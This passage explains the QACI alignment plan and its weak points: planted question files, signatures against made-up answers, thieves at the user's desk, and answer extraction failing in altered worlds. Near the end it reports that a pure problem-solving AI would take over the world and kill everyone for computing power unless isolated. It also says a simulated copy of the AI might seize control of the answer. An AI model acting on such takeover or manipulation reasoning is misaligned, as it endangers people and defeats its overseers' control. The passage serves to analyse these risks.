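Deliberate copies are a bigger danger than accidental ones, because an attacker who planted a copy of the question could supply the answers. Leake and Persson therefore prefer the matching file closest to its expected time. To stop the AI and the programs that locate the files from making up answers, they also require each answer to carry a signature that would take too much computation for either to produce.

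The real question and answer both exist before the AI starts, so the AI can't change them by manipulating the user later. It also can't change the answers to imagined questions. Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* describes the AI's goal as a fixed mathematical expression that takes no input, so its true value is already determined. The AI can only make better or worse guesses about that value, as with an unknown digit of π.

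Demski's example of the ideal society suggests that a fixed answer may still be unsafe. If an imagined user ran a copy of the AI to help with the question, the copy might be able to take control of the answer. The signature doesn't obviously prevent this, because the imagined user's computer would still sign whatever file it sent.

QACI also places the human's node at a file, so it has the same weakness as a node at the keyboard. If a thief sat down at the user's desk during one of the imagined days, the thief's answer would count as the user's. Designers can guard the room on the real day, but an unusual question might lead to an imagined day that is very different from the real one.

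Programs that find the file in the real world may also fail in altered ones. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* says that the extraction would return "garbage" in the vast majority of other worlds. The hope is that extraction works often enough for the right answers to stand out from the noise.

Computing the answer exactly would require simulating the history of the universe, which no AI could do. Leake replies that people often make sensible guesses about questions like this. Someone can guess what a friend is thinking about without simulating the friend's brain, and a capable AI should guess better than a person can.

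That reply assumes an AI whose only goal is to solve the mathematical problem. Leake acknowledges that such an AI would not care about the world around it and, if it could, would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power. The designers would have to isolate it so that its only way to affect the world was the one action it was built to output.
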